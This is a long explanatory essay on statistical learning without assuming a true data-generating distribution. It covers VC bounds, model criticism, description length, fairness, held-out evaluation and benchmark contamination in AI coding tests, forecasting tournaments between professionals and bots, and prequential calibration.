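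The theorem depends on how flexible the rules are, as measured by their VC dimension (named after Vapnik and his colleague Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of cases that rules of a given kind can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "predict default if income is below a cut-off" can label one applicant either way, depending on the cut-off. But no cut-off labels the richer of two applicants a defaulter and the poorer one a non-defaulter, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules that add up nine features with adjustable weights and compare the total with an adjustable cut-off have a VC dimension of 10.

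The urn holds l + k cases, each with its features and a yes-or-no outcome. Someone draws l of them at random, without putting any back, and uses them for training. A draw is bad if any rule of the chosen kind has error rates on the l training cases and the k remaining cases that differ by more than ε. If the VC dimension is h, k is at least as large as l, and l is greater than 2/ε, then

share of bad draws < 9 × (2l)ʰ/h! × e^(−ε²l/4).

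The proof compares the training cases with an imaginary test set of the same size. For any one pattern of right and wrong answers, the share of draws that put far more of the wrong answers in one set than in the other shrinks exponentially with l, which gives the last factor. Even if there are infinitely many rules, they can produce only a limited number of patterns on 2l cases, which is where (2l)ʰ/h! comes from.

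For a VC dimension of 10 and a difference of 0.1, the bound is as follows:

| Training cases | Upper limit on the share of bad draws |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | 4 billion (no information) |
| 40,000 | 0.99 |
| 42,000 | 0.01 |
| 45,000 | 0.00001 |
| 50,000 | 0.0000000001 |

The bound is uninformative up to about 40,000 cases and then falls rapidly toward zero, because its exponential factor shrinks faster than its power of l grows. It is also very conservative, and rules this simple would normally need far fewer cases.

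Vapnik's original theorem has the same expression on the right-hand side, so dropping the distribution doesn't weaken the result. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that the success of machine learning is not evidence for a true distribution, because we can understand learning without one. They are right that the mathematics doesn't need one, but their theorem still requires a random draw, which a lender doesn't make when training a rule on this year's loans and applying it to next year's.

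Suppose an urn contains 50,000 loans from one year, of which 5% default, and 50,000 from the next year, of which 17% default. The rule "everyone repays" is therefore wrong 12 percentage points more often on the second year's loans. Fewer than one in seven billion ways of dividing the urn in half produce a gap that large for any rule in the class. But the division by date is one of them, and it is the one the lender faces. Treating that division as a random draw requires judging the two years' loans exchangeable.

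The theorem applies when the investigator can draw the cases at random. Suppose a tax office has a million returns for the past year, and a thorough audit of any return would show whether it contains a serious error. The office audits 50,000 returns chosen at random, trains a rule with a VC dimension of 10 on the results, and uses the rule to flag suspicious returns among the other 950,000. Except in extremely rare draws, the rule's error rate on those returns will be within 10 points of its error rate on the audited ones, even if taxpayers copy one another's tricks. For next year's returns, the office would have to draw a new sample or assume that taxpayers hadn't changed their behavior much, for instance by learning what the rule looks for.

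## Using a distribution as a model without believing in it

Many statisticians who write down a data-generating distribution don't think it exists. They use it as physicists use a frictionless plane. A block on a frictionless 30-degree slope gains 4.9 metres per second of speed every second. With slight friction (a coefficient of 0.05), it gains about 9% less. The simple calculation is useful even though no real plane is frictionless, and a physicist who needs a better answer can add a term for friction.

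The i.i.d. assumption can work the same way for loans. It ignores recessions, which affect all borrowers at once, and a model can account for them by adding a correlation between borrowers. Leaving that correlation out does no harm to an estimate of this year's default rate, but it makes the margin of error for the long-run rate far too small.

### "All models are wrong"

The statistician George Box summed up this attitude in the line "all models are wrong, but some are useful". SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces it to a paper for a conference in April 1978. The blog post *All models are wrong, but some are useful* (2024) quotes a passage from that paper about the ideal gas law, which links a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. No real gas fits the law exactly, but it is often close, and its form reflects how molecules behave. Box thought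 there was no need to ask whether such a model is true, only whether it is "illuminating and useful".

Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, applies this idea to probability. A statistician can temporarily treat data as if a repeatable random process had produced them and work out what would follow, without ever concluding that one did. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) similarly describes statistical models as "small fictional worlds". For Hennig, calling loans i.i.d. means deciding to ignore their differences for a particular purpose. We have to make some decision like this, because we could learn nothing about one loan from another if every loan were unique in every relevant way.

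Hennig's example of a careless decision involves a 2005 study that pooled eight trials of homeopathy, with several thousand patients, and found the results compatible with a placebo effect. The study modelled the differences between the trials as i.i.d. random variation, even though two trials used remedies chosen for each patient, which many homeopaths consider the only proper method. This model also made the effective sample size eight, the number of trials, rather than the number of patients. An editorial in *The Lancet* nevertheless announced "The end of homeopathy" and said the time for further research investment had passed. Hennig replies that, on the statistics alone, the study could equally support a call for more trials. He is right about the statistics, though there are other reasons to doubt homeopathy.

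Hennig objects to Box's word "wrong" because it suggests that a model could have been right, or nearly right. Hennig thinks a probability model can't even be approximately true, because we can't define a distance between a distribution and a reality that isn't a distribution. That makes a distribution a stranger idealisation than a frictionless plane, since a physicist can measure friction. We can still measure the distance between a model and some data.

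He also denies that de Finetti escapes the problem by treating probabilities as opinions. A person who judges a sequence exchangeable can never learn from it that the order matters. After 50 ones, 50 zeros, 50 ones and 23 zeros, most people would expect another zero, but someone committed to exchangeability must ignore the order. Real opinions do respond to such patterns, so exchangeability is an idealisation too.

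### Checking a model against data it could have produced

A probability model can generate artificial data, and if these look nothing like the real data, something is wrong with the model. *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example that can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose a lender expects about 20% of a certain kind of applicant to default, and is as confident of this as 20 earlier loans would justify. The lender then makes ten loans. Three defaults would be no surprise, since the model produces a number at least as improbable as three about half the time. (Box gives 42%, but his formula yields 49%.) Eight defaults would be very surprising, since the model produces a number at least as improbable as eight only 0.13% of the time.

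Bayes' rule combines the expected 20% with the observed 80% to give a forecast of 40%, which is close to neither. The calculation does not reveal the conflict between them. Box concluded that statisticians need two kinds of reasoning: estimation, in which they assume that the model is right and work out its unknown quantities, and criticism, in which they decide whether to keep the model.

Criticizing a model takes more than comparing it with the other models under consideration. Box imagines three models with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The third looks certain, but if a fourth model that nobody has thought of is a thousand times more probable than the other three together, the third model's probability falls to about 0.1%. Similarly, the lender who considered only default rates of 5% and 15% was almost certain of 15% after seeing 1,000 defaults in 10,000 loans. Simulating data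 from the lender's own model would reveal the problem, because the simulated data would contain about 500 defaults or about 1,500, and practically never 1,000.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, hold that every current model in social science is false, and that enough data would reject any of them. They treat rejection as a way to learn. Gelman's team modelled how Americans vote by income and state, at first assuming that income had the same effect in every state. Graphs of the fitted model didn't match the survey answers. When the team let the effect vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. That model failed too after the 2008 election, and they expanded it again.

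Whoever checks a model has to decide which features of the data matter. Under the fair-coin model, a sequence of 50 heads, 50 tails, 50 heads and 50 tails is as probable as any other sequence of 200 tosses. To see that the model fits badly, the checker has to look at the length of the runs, because the model produces a run of 50 in fewer than one in a trillion such sequences. Similarly, for the loans, the checker has to think of comparing the years.

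### What a wrong model estimates

If every model is wrong, it is natural to ask what we learn by fitting one. The standard answer uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a distribution q describes data that come from a distribution p:

D(p‖q) = sum over all cases x of p(x) × log₂(p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Suppose the lender's original table is true. It says 20% of applicants have missed a payment, and 30% of them default, compared with 5% of the rest. A lender who ignores missed payments fits a model with one default rate for everybody. The divergence is 0.093 if that rate is 5%, 0.079 if it is 15%, and reaches its minimum of 0.064 at 10%.

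The usual way to fit a model is to choose the member of the family that makes the records most probable. As the number of i.i.d. records grows, this choice approaches the member with the smallest divergence from the truth, so the lender will end up at 10%. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) calls such a value "pseudo-true" and credits the idea to papers by Hirotugu Akaike in 1973 and Halbert White in 1982.

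This gives us a reason to use a wrong model, but it assumes a true distribution, the p in the formula, for the model to be closest to. If we replaced p with the observed frequencies in the lender's 10,000 records, 10% would still be the closest single rate, but that would be a fact about those records, with no guarantee for later loans.

Which wrong model is closest also depends on the mix of cases. In the earlier example of covariate shift, the closest single rate rises from 10% to 15% when more applicants have missed a payment.

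### Doing without truth

In 1978 the Finnish information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle, a way of choosing models that needs no true distribution. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of a data set is the one that gives the shortest description of it. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) gives an early version in which the description consists of the model followed by the data encoded with the model's help. An outcome to which the model gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits to record, so more likely outcomes take fewer bits.

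Suppose the lender's 10,000 records match the table exactly. With a single default rate of 10%, each default takes 3.32 bits and each repayment 0.15 bits, for a total of about 4,690 bits. With separate rates for people who have and haven't missed a payment, the total is about 4,054 bits. The single-rate model therefore uses 636 more bits, or about 0.064 per loan, which is the divergence.

Describing the model takes bits too. A rate estimated from 10,000 records is accurate to roughly one part in 100, and picking one of 100 values takes 6.6 bits, far fewer than the 636 it saves. But if the lender splits applicants by surname into two equal halves with default rates of 10.2% and 9.8%, using a second rate saves only about a third of a bit. That is less than it takes to state the rate, so the shorter description leaves surnames out.

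This balances simplicity against fit, as Lewis's best system does, but for the data in hand instead of the whole history of the world. The answer depends on which models the statistician has a code for. It also describes past data, so a lender who uses it to forecast has to assume that next year's loans will compress in the same way.

The statistician Laurie Davies objects even to behaving as if a model were true. In a passage that Hennig quotes, Davies accepts that a water sample contains a true amount of copper, but not that a model has a true parameter value. In *On p-values* (2016), a model is adequate if typical data sets generated under it look like the real one. Many models can be adequate at once. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (2010) notes that Davies judges adequacy at the actual sample size, so whether a model is adequate depends on the amount of data. For example,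 a model that gives a coin a 50% chance of landing on the side it started on would probably pass after 1,000 flips, but it failed after 350,757.

Davies (2024), in *An Approximation Based Theory to Linear Regression*, applies the idea to formulas that add up weighted measurements. One data set gives the riboflavin output and 4,088 gene measurements for each of 71 samples of bacteria. Davies calls a formula valid if every gene in it beats random noise, meaning that the best of about 4,000 columns of random numbers would have less than a 1% chance of fitting the data better than that gene does. The statistician generates the random numbers, so the calculation holds for any data.

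A half-hour search found 243 valid formulas. The best two use 10 and 11 genes and share none of them, yet their fitted values have a correlation of 0.96. A researcher looking for the true model would have to choose between them, but Davies reports both. The calculation doesn't show how well either formula would predict a 72nd sample.

We can also make predictions without a true model. *Online Prediction for Streaming Observational Data* (Clarke and Chanda, 2025) uses three classes of problem. In an M-closed problem, one of the candidate models is true. In an M-complete problem, a true model exists but isn't among the candidates, perhaps because it is too complicated to write down. In an M-open problem, there is no true model that anyone could usefully identify, and we can only compare predictions with outcomes.

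One method for M-open problems, from the Soviet information theorist Yuri Shtarkov, is designed to stay close to whichever candidate model turns out best. Suppose there are two loans, and each model uses a single default rate, between 0 and 100%, for both. If both loans default, the best model in hindsight gave that result a probability of 1, and likewise if neither defaults. If one defaults, the best model used a rate of 50% and gave a probability of 1/4 to the order that occurred. These four probabilities, 1, 1, 1/4 and 1/4, add up to 2.5. Dividing each by 2.5 gives a forecast of 40% for two defaults, 40% for none, and 10% for each order of one default and one repayment. Whatever happens, the best model gave the result exactly 2.5 times the probability that the forecast did.

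For 10,000 loans, the same method does only about 7 bits worse than the best expert, out of several thousand, without any assumption about where the loans come from. But if no single default rate predicts the loans well, matching the best expert still means predicting poorly.

### "The real chances"

Höltgen and Williamson expect the objection that all models are wrong. They reply that we need to know how a model is wrong, and that the idealisation of a true distribution does harm in social settings. Their clearest case is the Austrian employment service's model for allocating job training. The service claimed that its predictions had "the highest objectivity possible" because they followed "the real chances".

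The service has to choose which years of data to use and what to record about each person. If real chances exist, a low average error seems to show that the predictions are close to them, and these choices become technical details. Otherwise, the service has to defend the choices on their merits.

The standard theory doesn't support the service's claim either. A low loss can mean that the predictions are close to the true probabilities or that the outcomes were easy to predict. As the comparison of near-optimal models showed, equally accurate models can disagree by 20 points about the same person. A careful person who believed in the true distribution would have reported that uncertainty.

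Careless use caused the false claim, but the assumption made it easy, because nobody can claim to follow real chances without believing they exist. Dropping the assumption might not help much, since the service could have said that its model was the most accurate available, and most jobseekers would have found that just as hard to argue with.

### Fairness and the optimum

The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible expected loss, so a fairness requirement cannot lower that loss and may raise it. Höltgen and Williamson object that this makes fairness look like a departure from the right answer. They also criticize some fairness researchers for describing real models as probably close to Bayes-optimal.

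Their evidence comes from an earlier study by Höltgen and Nuria Oliver. On three large data sets, they compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they could use a protected attribute, a trait such as sex or race that discrimination law covers. Leaving the attribute out cut disparate impact, a measure of how unequally a model's decisions treat different groups, by 15 to 80%. Accuracy hardly fell and sometimes rose.

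These results are consistent with the theorem, which is about the best possible rule, not trained models. But they undermine the claim that trained models can't become fairer without losing accuracy.

Even when a decision rule is as accurate as possible, making it fairer can reduce accuracy very little. Suppose a lender rejects everyone whose probability of default is above 50%, and 5% of applicants have a probability between 50% and 52%. Approving them instead lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.2 percentage points. If all of them belong to a group that makes up a quarter of applicants, that group's approval rate rises by 20 percentage points. Someone who believes in a true distribution can do this calculation, so the assumption doesn't imply that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy.

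Treating the lowest average loss as the right goal is more questionable. Höltgen and Williamson point out that the average is only one way of combining losses, and that we often care more about the people for whom a model does worst. But someone who assumes a distribution can choose a different goal just as easily.

### Who chooses the inputs

The third complaint is that the theory starts from a given set of features, so choosing them looks like a preliminary step. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method, and that this method includes choosing which features of a case to consider. Even a gambler who gives each face of a 20-sided die a probability of 1/20 has chosen to ignore the croupier, the table and the throw.

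Assuming a true distribution encourages the bad habit of recording every feature, because if we knew that distribution, an extra feature could never make the best predictions worse. With limited data, an extra feature can make predictions worse, as it sometimes did in the study of protected attributes. Ordinary statistical theory predicts this too, so the mistake is to treat a result about unlimited data as advice about real data.

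Replacing the distribution with a finite population still leaves the choice of features implicit, because the finite-urn theorem also starts with cases whose features someone has already chosen. But a finite population requires people to specify its members, which is an advantage over a distribution with no stated time period or place.

Someone who stops believing in a true distribution still has to ask who collected the data, from whom, and who is missing. *The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, compares errors in psychology and machine learning. It criticises researchers in both fields for holding implausible beliefs about how their data arose, but it also rejects the idea that high accuracy on a huge data set "absolves one from having to consider a true data generating process".

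### Where the critics allow it

Höltgen and Williamson still accept the assumption as a useful idealisation for gambling devices and for computer programs that generate random numbers. In a footnote they add that many languages may be stable enough to make it harmless, although dialects can cause problems.

Language is a harder case than roulette. Clarke and Chanda suggest that predicting the next piece of great literature from all the earlier ones may be an M-open problem. This is compatible with the footnote if the footnote concerns everyday usage, since grammar changes slowly and great novels are supposed to be new. But the texts in a data set can change even when the rules of English are stable, as the web text did from year to year.

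## What a score on held-out data shows

Someone who doubts that true distributions exist still has to find out whether a predictor works, and will probably use the standard test, which is to shuffle the records, fit a rule to one part, score it on the rest, and attach a margin of error to the score. That margin applies to far fewer cases than people often assume.

### Plus or minus 2.5 points

Suppose a hospital trains a program to tell from an X-ray whether a bone is broken. It has another 50,000 X-rays that it didn't use for training, and radiologists read 1,000 of these, chosen at random. The program agrees with the radiologists on 800, so its measured accuracy is 80%. The standard error is

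√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000) ≈ 0.0126,

or 1.26 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side. The hospital would report 80%, plus or minus 2.5 points.

This is the auditor's calculation with X-rays in place of paper files. The interval is for the program's accuracy on all 50,000 X-rays and doesn't apply to any others.

Most researchers can't claim even that much, because they score every record they hold back. If the hospital had held back only 1,000 X-rays, it would know the program's exact accuracy on them, and the margin of 2.5 points would have to apply to X-rays outside the archive. The margin would then be valid only if the archive were like a random sample from a larger collection, and usually nobody drew it that way.

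The program's accuracy on next year's patients can easily fall outside the interval. Suppose the program is right about 90% of adults and 50% of children, and a quarter of the archive's X-rays show children. Then its accuracy is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50%, or 80%. If a children's clinic nearby closes and the share of children rises to 40%, accuracy falls to 74%, even though accuracy within each group has not changed. Reading all 50,000 X-rays would remove the margin of error, but next year's accuracy would still be 74%. A hospital abroad may also have different machines, which could change the accuracy within each group.

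The margin also assumes that the hospital chose the program before the test. If the hospital tests 20 programs that are all really 80% accurate, and their errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 82.4% on average. Careful researchers therefore use a test set once, but a field often shares the same public test set for years.

### The best predictor for every task

Accuracy is a crude score for a program that gives probabilities, because it treats 51% and 99% as the same answer. Losses such as squared error are more informative, and the best ones are proper. A loss is proper if a forecaster who thinks an outcome has probability p can't expect a lower loss by announcing some number other than p. The algebra for the lender's table showed that squared error is proper. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, is proper too.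 Its expected value for a forecast q is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. The absolute error, |Y − q|, isn't proper. If an applicant has a 30% chance of default, a forecast of 30% has an expected absolute error of 0.42, but a forecast of 0% has only 0.30, so the loss rewards a forecaster for exaggerating.

If there is a true P(Y|X), it is the best possible forecast under every proper loss for every group of people who share the same features. Höltgen and Williamson argue that without this common target, it is hard to separate a trained predictor from the task it was trained for.

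Real models don't predict the true probabilities exactly, if such probabilities exist, so the choice of loss matters whether or not we assume a true distribution. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a 1% chance of default and the other half have a 50% chance.

| | Forecast for the safe half | Forecast for the risky half | Extra squared error | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 1% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
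| Model A | 0.01% | 50% | 0.00005 | 0.018 |
| Model B | 1% | 60% | 0.005 | 0.010 |

Model A is better under squared error and model B is better under log loss, which heavily penalizes giving a very low probability to something that then happens. Someone choosing between them has to decide which mistakes matter more, and knowing that a perfect model would do best under both losses doesn't help.

We also lose less than it first seems by giving up the true distribution. In a finite population, the observed frequency in each group is still the best forecast for that population under every proper loss, by the same algebra. But we no longer have a reason to think the same frequencies would be best for another population. And if everyone's combination of features is unique, the best forecast is a list of each person's outcome, which nobody can know in advance and which is useless for predicting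 anyone else's.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers used for about a decade to test image-recognition programs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each collection to find out how well scores on the original test sets carried over to new pictures. For ImageNet, they returned to the photo-sharing site Flickr, took pictures uploaded in about the same period, and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they returned to the larger collection that its pictures came from, and two graduate students took the role of the original labellers.

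Every program was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet program dropped from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 pictures, so random sampling could explain a drop of only about one point.

The newest programs lost the least accuracy on the new test sets. If the drop had come from researchers' years of tuning to the old test sets, the newest programs should have lost the most, since they came after the most rounds of tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the programs hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they got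 the original ImageNet scores back almost exactly.

In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the ImageNet drop to a bias in how the team matched the new pictures to the old ones. The team used workers' votes to judge how clearly a picture showed its label, but with only a few votes per picture, some pictures looked clearer than they were. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained after correcting for this.

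Recht and colleagues described a "true" distribution behind each test set, but acknowledged that researchers typically can't define these distributions precisely. If the difficulty of a test set depends on how many annotators must approve each photograph, it is hard to see what the true distribution of labelled photographs would be. The ranking of programs was stable, however, so the old test set was still a good guide for someone who only wanted to know which program to use.

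### Questions from an imagined pool

Researchers test language models, the AI programs that produce text, on fixed sets of questions or tasks called benchmarks. People write or collect these questions rather than drawing them at random. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating them as random draws anyway, from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" larger pool. The benchmark score then estimates the model's average score over the whole pool, and the usual formula gives its margin of error. The programming benchmark HumanEval has 164 questions, so a score of 84% has a margin of nearly 6 points.

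Miller's example compares two imaginary models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval and by 2.7 on a set of school mathematics questions in several languages, so it seems to win on two of the three tests. Miller then compares the models question by question, which reduces the margins of error because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Galleon's lead is between 1.2 and 3.8 points, but both of Dreadnought's leads could be due to chance.

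Related questions, like loans from the same year, carry less information than the same number of independent ones. The reading benchmark DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error roughly tripled, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much information as 1,040 independent ones. Miller also calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models requires about 970 independent questions.

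Scores vary for two reasons. The first is that a language model usually picks its words using a random number generator, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. This is an actual random process, and anyone can reduce its effect by asking each question many times. In one of Miller's examples, this removes two-thirds of the variance. The remaining third comes from the choice of questions, which are treated as a sample from an imagined pool. A researcher can ignore this third when measuring only how well a model does on these 164 problems, but not when measuring how well it programs.

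Nobody can say which questions are in Miller's pool, so it has the same weakness as Fisher's infinite hypothetical population. But the margin of error is still useful, because a lead that could easily have disappeared on another 164 questions of the same kind is a poor reason to choose one model over the other.

### Tasks the models had already seen

Some of the most damaging findings about benchmarks since 2024 have concerned errors that Miller's margins of error don't include. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and then hidden automatic tests check the result. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%. If the tasks were independent draws from a larger pool, the margin of error would be about 3.4 points.

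That month, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of them had serious flaws, such as tests that reject correct solutions. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions. The auditors chose difficult tasks, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but it amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of all 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%.

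OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, presumably because the projects' code is public and was in their training data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option that the description left out, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

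So the tasks weren't really held out, and a high score could partly reflect memorised answers. Formulas for sampling error can't correct for this, because they don't account for the model's earlier exposure to these particular questions. A model could have memorised half of a benchmark's answers and still have a very narrow confidence interval around its score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Epoch AI, a research group that runs SWE-bench Verified independently, now labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its tools and raised its limits on how much text a model could process, so a score describes a model together with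 its set-up.

The ranking of models may hold up better than their scores, as it did for ImageNet. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined a coding benchmark with 98 graded stages. In 25 of them, at least one test depends on a name or file location that the instructions don't state and a model couldn't infer. Removing the affected tests didn't change the ranking of 35 published runs, but it changed scores within individual projects. The flawed tests had favoured models that reproduce the names the original programmers chose, as we'd expect models that had memorised the code to do.

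Even a perfect ranking on such tests may not reflect what users care about. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed fixes for 95 of its tasks. They would have rejected many of the fixes that passed the tests.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard include an audit trail with audit results, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The tasks still wouldn't be a random sample, but readers would learn about errors that are often larger than the sampling error.

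### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting tournaments avoid leaked answers because their questions are about events that haven't happened yet. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of AI bots. In summer 2026, the ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of only 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier, the gap was 20 points.

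According to Metaculus's account of the spring tournament, it took the ten bots that did best on one set of questions and compared them with the professionals on 99 others, so luck on the first set gave a bot no advantage on the second. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus scored the two teams against each other on every question, averaged the differences, and calculated an interval from how much they varied. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points, with an interval from 2.37 points in the bots' favour to 4.87 points in the professionals'.

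This calculation treats the questions as the sample and the two teams as fixed. Wilson also compares the summer gap with the variation from question to question, and gets a p-value of 0.935. This means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. A gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the summer results are compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either team. Metaculus warned about the similar spring result that there wasn't enough data to conclude that the teams were equal, although people call such a result a statistical tie.

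The scoring rule also affected the result. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, which would happen by luck only about 1% of the time if the teams were equal and the questions independent. But many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the teams' average scores were nearly equal. Metaculus's scores are based on log loss, and under a loss less harsh on confident mistakes, one team might have had a clearer lead.

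The 99 questions were also not a random sample of future events. One, for instance, was about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and all of them concerned the same few months of news. If several depended on the same war or share price, the real uncertainty is larger than the interval suggests. The result also depends on which bots take part. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament lost to the professionals by about 12 points.

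A comparison between AI models and people is much stronger when both answer the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding forecasting records, but the Institute last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024. The comparison therefore relies on a statistical extrapolation, which the Institute says becomes less reliable over time.

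### Scores that assume less

A hospital can learn more about next year by splitting its records by date. It trains the program on X-rays up to 2020 and tests it on those from 2021, then repeats this for each year up to 2025, training on all earlier X-rays. Suppose the five accuracies are 76%, 79%, 71%, 78% and 77%. If the hospital judges these five years and 2026 exchangeable, the probability that 2026 will be worse than all five is one in six (ignoring ties). This judgement concerns six years rather than every X-ray, and the hospital can identify things that would undermine it, such as a new type of scanner.

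Data can also be held out by place. Höltgen and Williamson quote a finding from *Retiring Adult*, the study of US census data, that moving a model from one state to another has unpredictable effects on its accuracy and fairness. A researcher can measure these effects by leaving out one state at a time, training on the others and testing on the missing one. The spread of the scores gives some idea of what to expect in a new place, as long as it isn't too different from all the old ones.

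It also helps to name the population a score describes. Hullman and colleagues complain that researchers in psychology and machine learning often leave it unspecified, which makes their claims hard to refute. For example, "The program is 80% accurate on X-rays taken at this hospital between 2021 and 2025" is easier to check than "The program is 80% accurate", and readers can see that it doesn't mention their own hospital. Höltgen and Williamson add that we need a reason to expect new cases to resemble the old ones, and that this depends on the model and the measure of success.

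Finally, an evaluator can report the score for each group of people as well as the average. The X-ray program's average accuracy is 80%, but its accuracy for children is only 50%. With both group scores, a hospital where 60% of patients are children can calculate an expected accuracy of 66%. No mix of adults and children can bring the average below the lowest group score, 50%, as long as the accuracy within each group stays the same. Hullman and colleagues note that groups with little data tend to have higher error rates, so the lowest group score can be far below the average.

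Small groups also make the worst group's score unreliable. If 1,000 X-rays come from 20 groups of 50 and the program is 80% accurate on every group, the worst group will score about 69% on average, by chance. Before the hospital concludes that the program fails a particular group, it should test that group again on new X-rays.

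## Judging forecasts without assuming a distribution

We can use a score on held-out data to judge how a model will do on new cases only if we have some reason to think that they will resemble the test cases. A more modest aim is to judge forecasts already made. In 1984 Dawid, who denied that prisoners have objective risks of violence, proposed judging forecasts only by comparing each one with the outcome that followed. He called the approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". *Prequential Analysis* compares the view of data behind it to Mark Twain's view of history as "just one darned thing after another".

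Suppose a weather forecaster announces the chance of rain each evening. When we judge the forecasts, if Monday was dry, it shouldn't matter what the forecaster would have said on Monday evening after a wet day. Many standard tests break this rule. A p-value usually depends on the probabilities of results that didn't occur, and calculating those requires knowing what the forecaster would have said after every possible run of weather. Dawid and Vovk, in *Prequential probability*, point out that there may be no underlying method, because some forecasters simply produce a number each day.

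Dawid and Vovk also state a stronger principle, under which the probability calculations that justify a test should give the same answer, at least in the long run, whatever distribution the forecaster had in mind. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid still called the prequential principle "rather vague", but added that nobody can avoid it when forecasting is a game against an opponent, because then only the forecasts and the outcomes can be compared.

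### A calibrated record

The best-known prequential test is calibration. Suppose a forecaster used only two numbers over 150 days:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days expected | Rainy days observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 36 | +6 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 37 | −3 |

The calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of the differences. Here it is 9 days out of 150, or 6%. If we write pₜ for the forecast on day t and yₜ for the outcome (1 for rain and 0 for none), the difference for a forecast value v is the sum of yₜ − pₜ over the days when pₜ was v.

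To tell whether 36 rainy days is too many, we can suppose that rain fell each time with exactly the announced probability. The number of rainy days would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or 4.6, so 36 is only 1.3 standard deviations above 30. This calculation uses only the forecasts and the outcomes.

*Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) gives the example of a Chicago forecaster who issued 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts between 1972 and 1976. According to the paper, the forecasts were so well calibrated that nobody could doubt the forecaster was doing a good job. Calibration alone doesn't justify that conclusion, since a forecaster who issues the same forecast every day can also be calibrated.

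Forecasters can also improve their calibration by misreporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster has said 30% on nine days, and it rained on two of them. Tonight the forecaster is certain it will rain. Saying 30% again would make the record three rainy days out of ten, a perfect match, but the squared error would be 0.49, compared with 0 for saying 100%. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, says that such cheating may work to a limited extent, but it needn't fool anyone who checks other selections of days.

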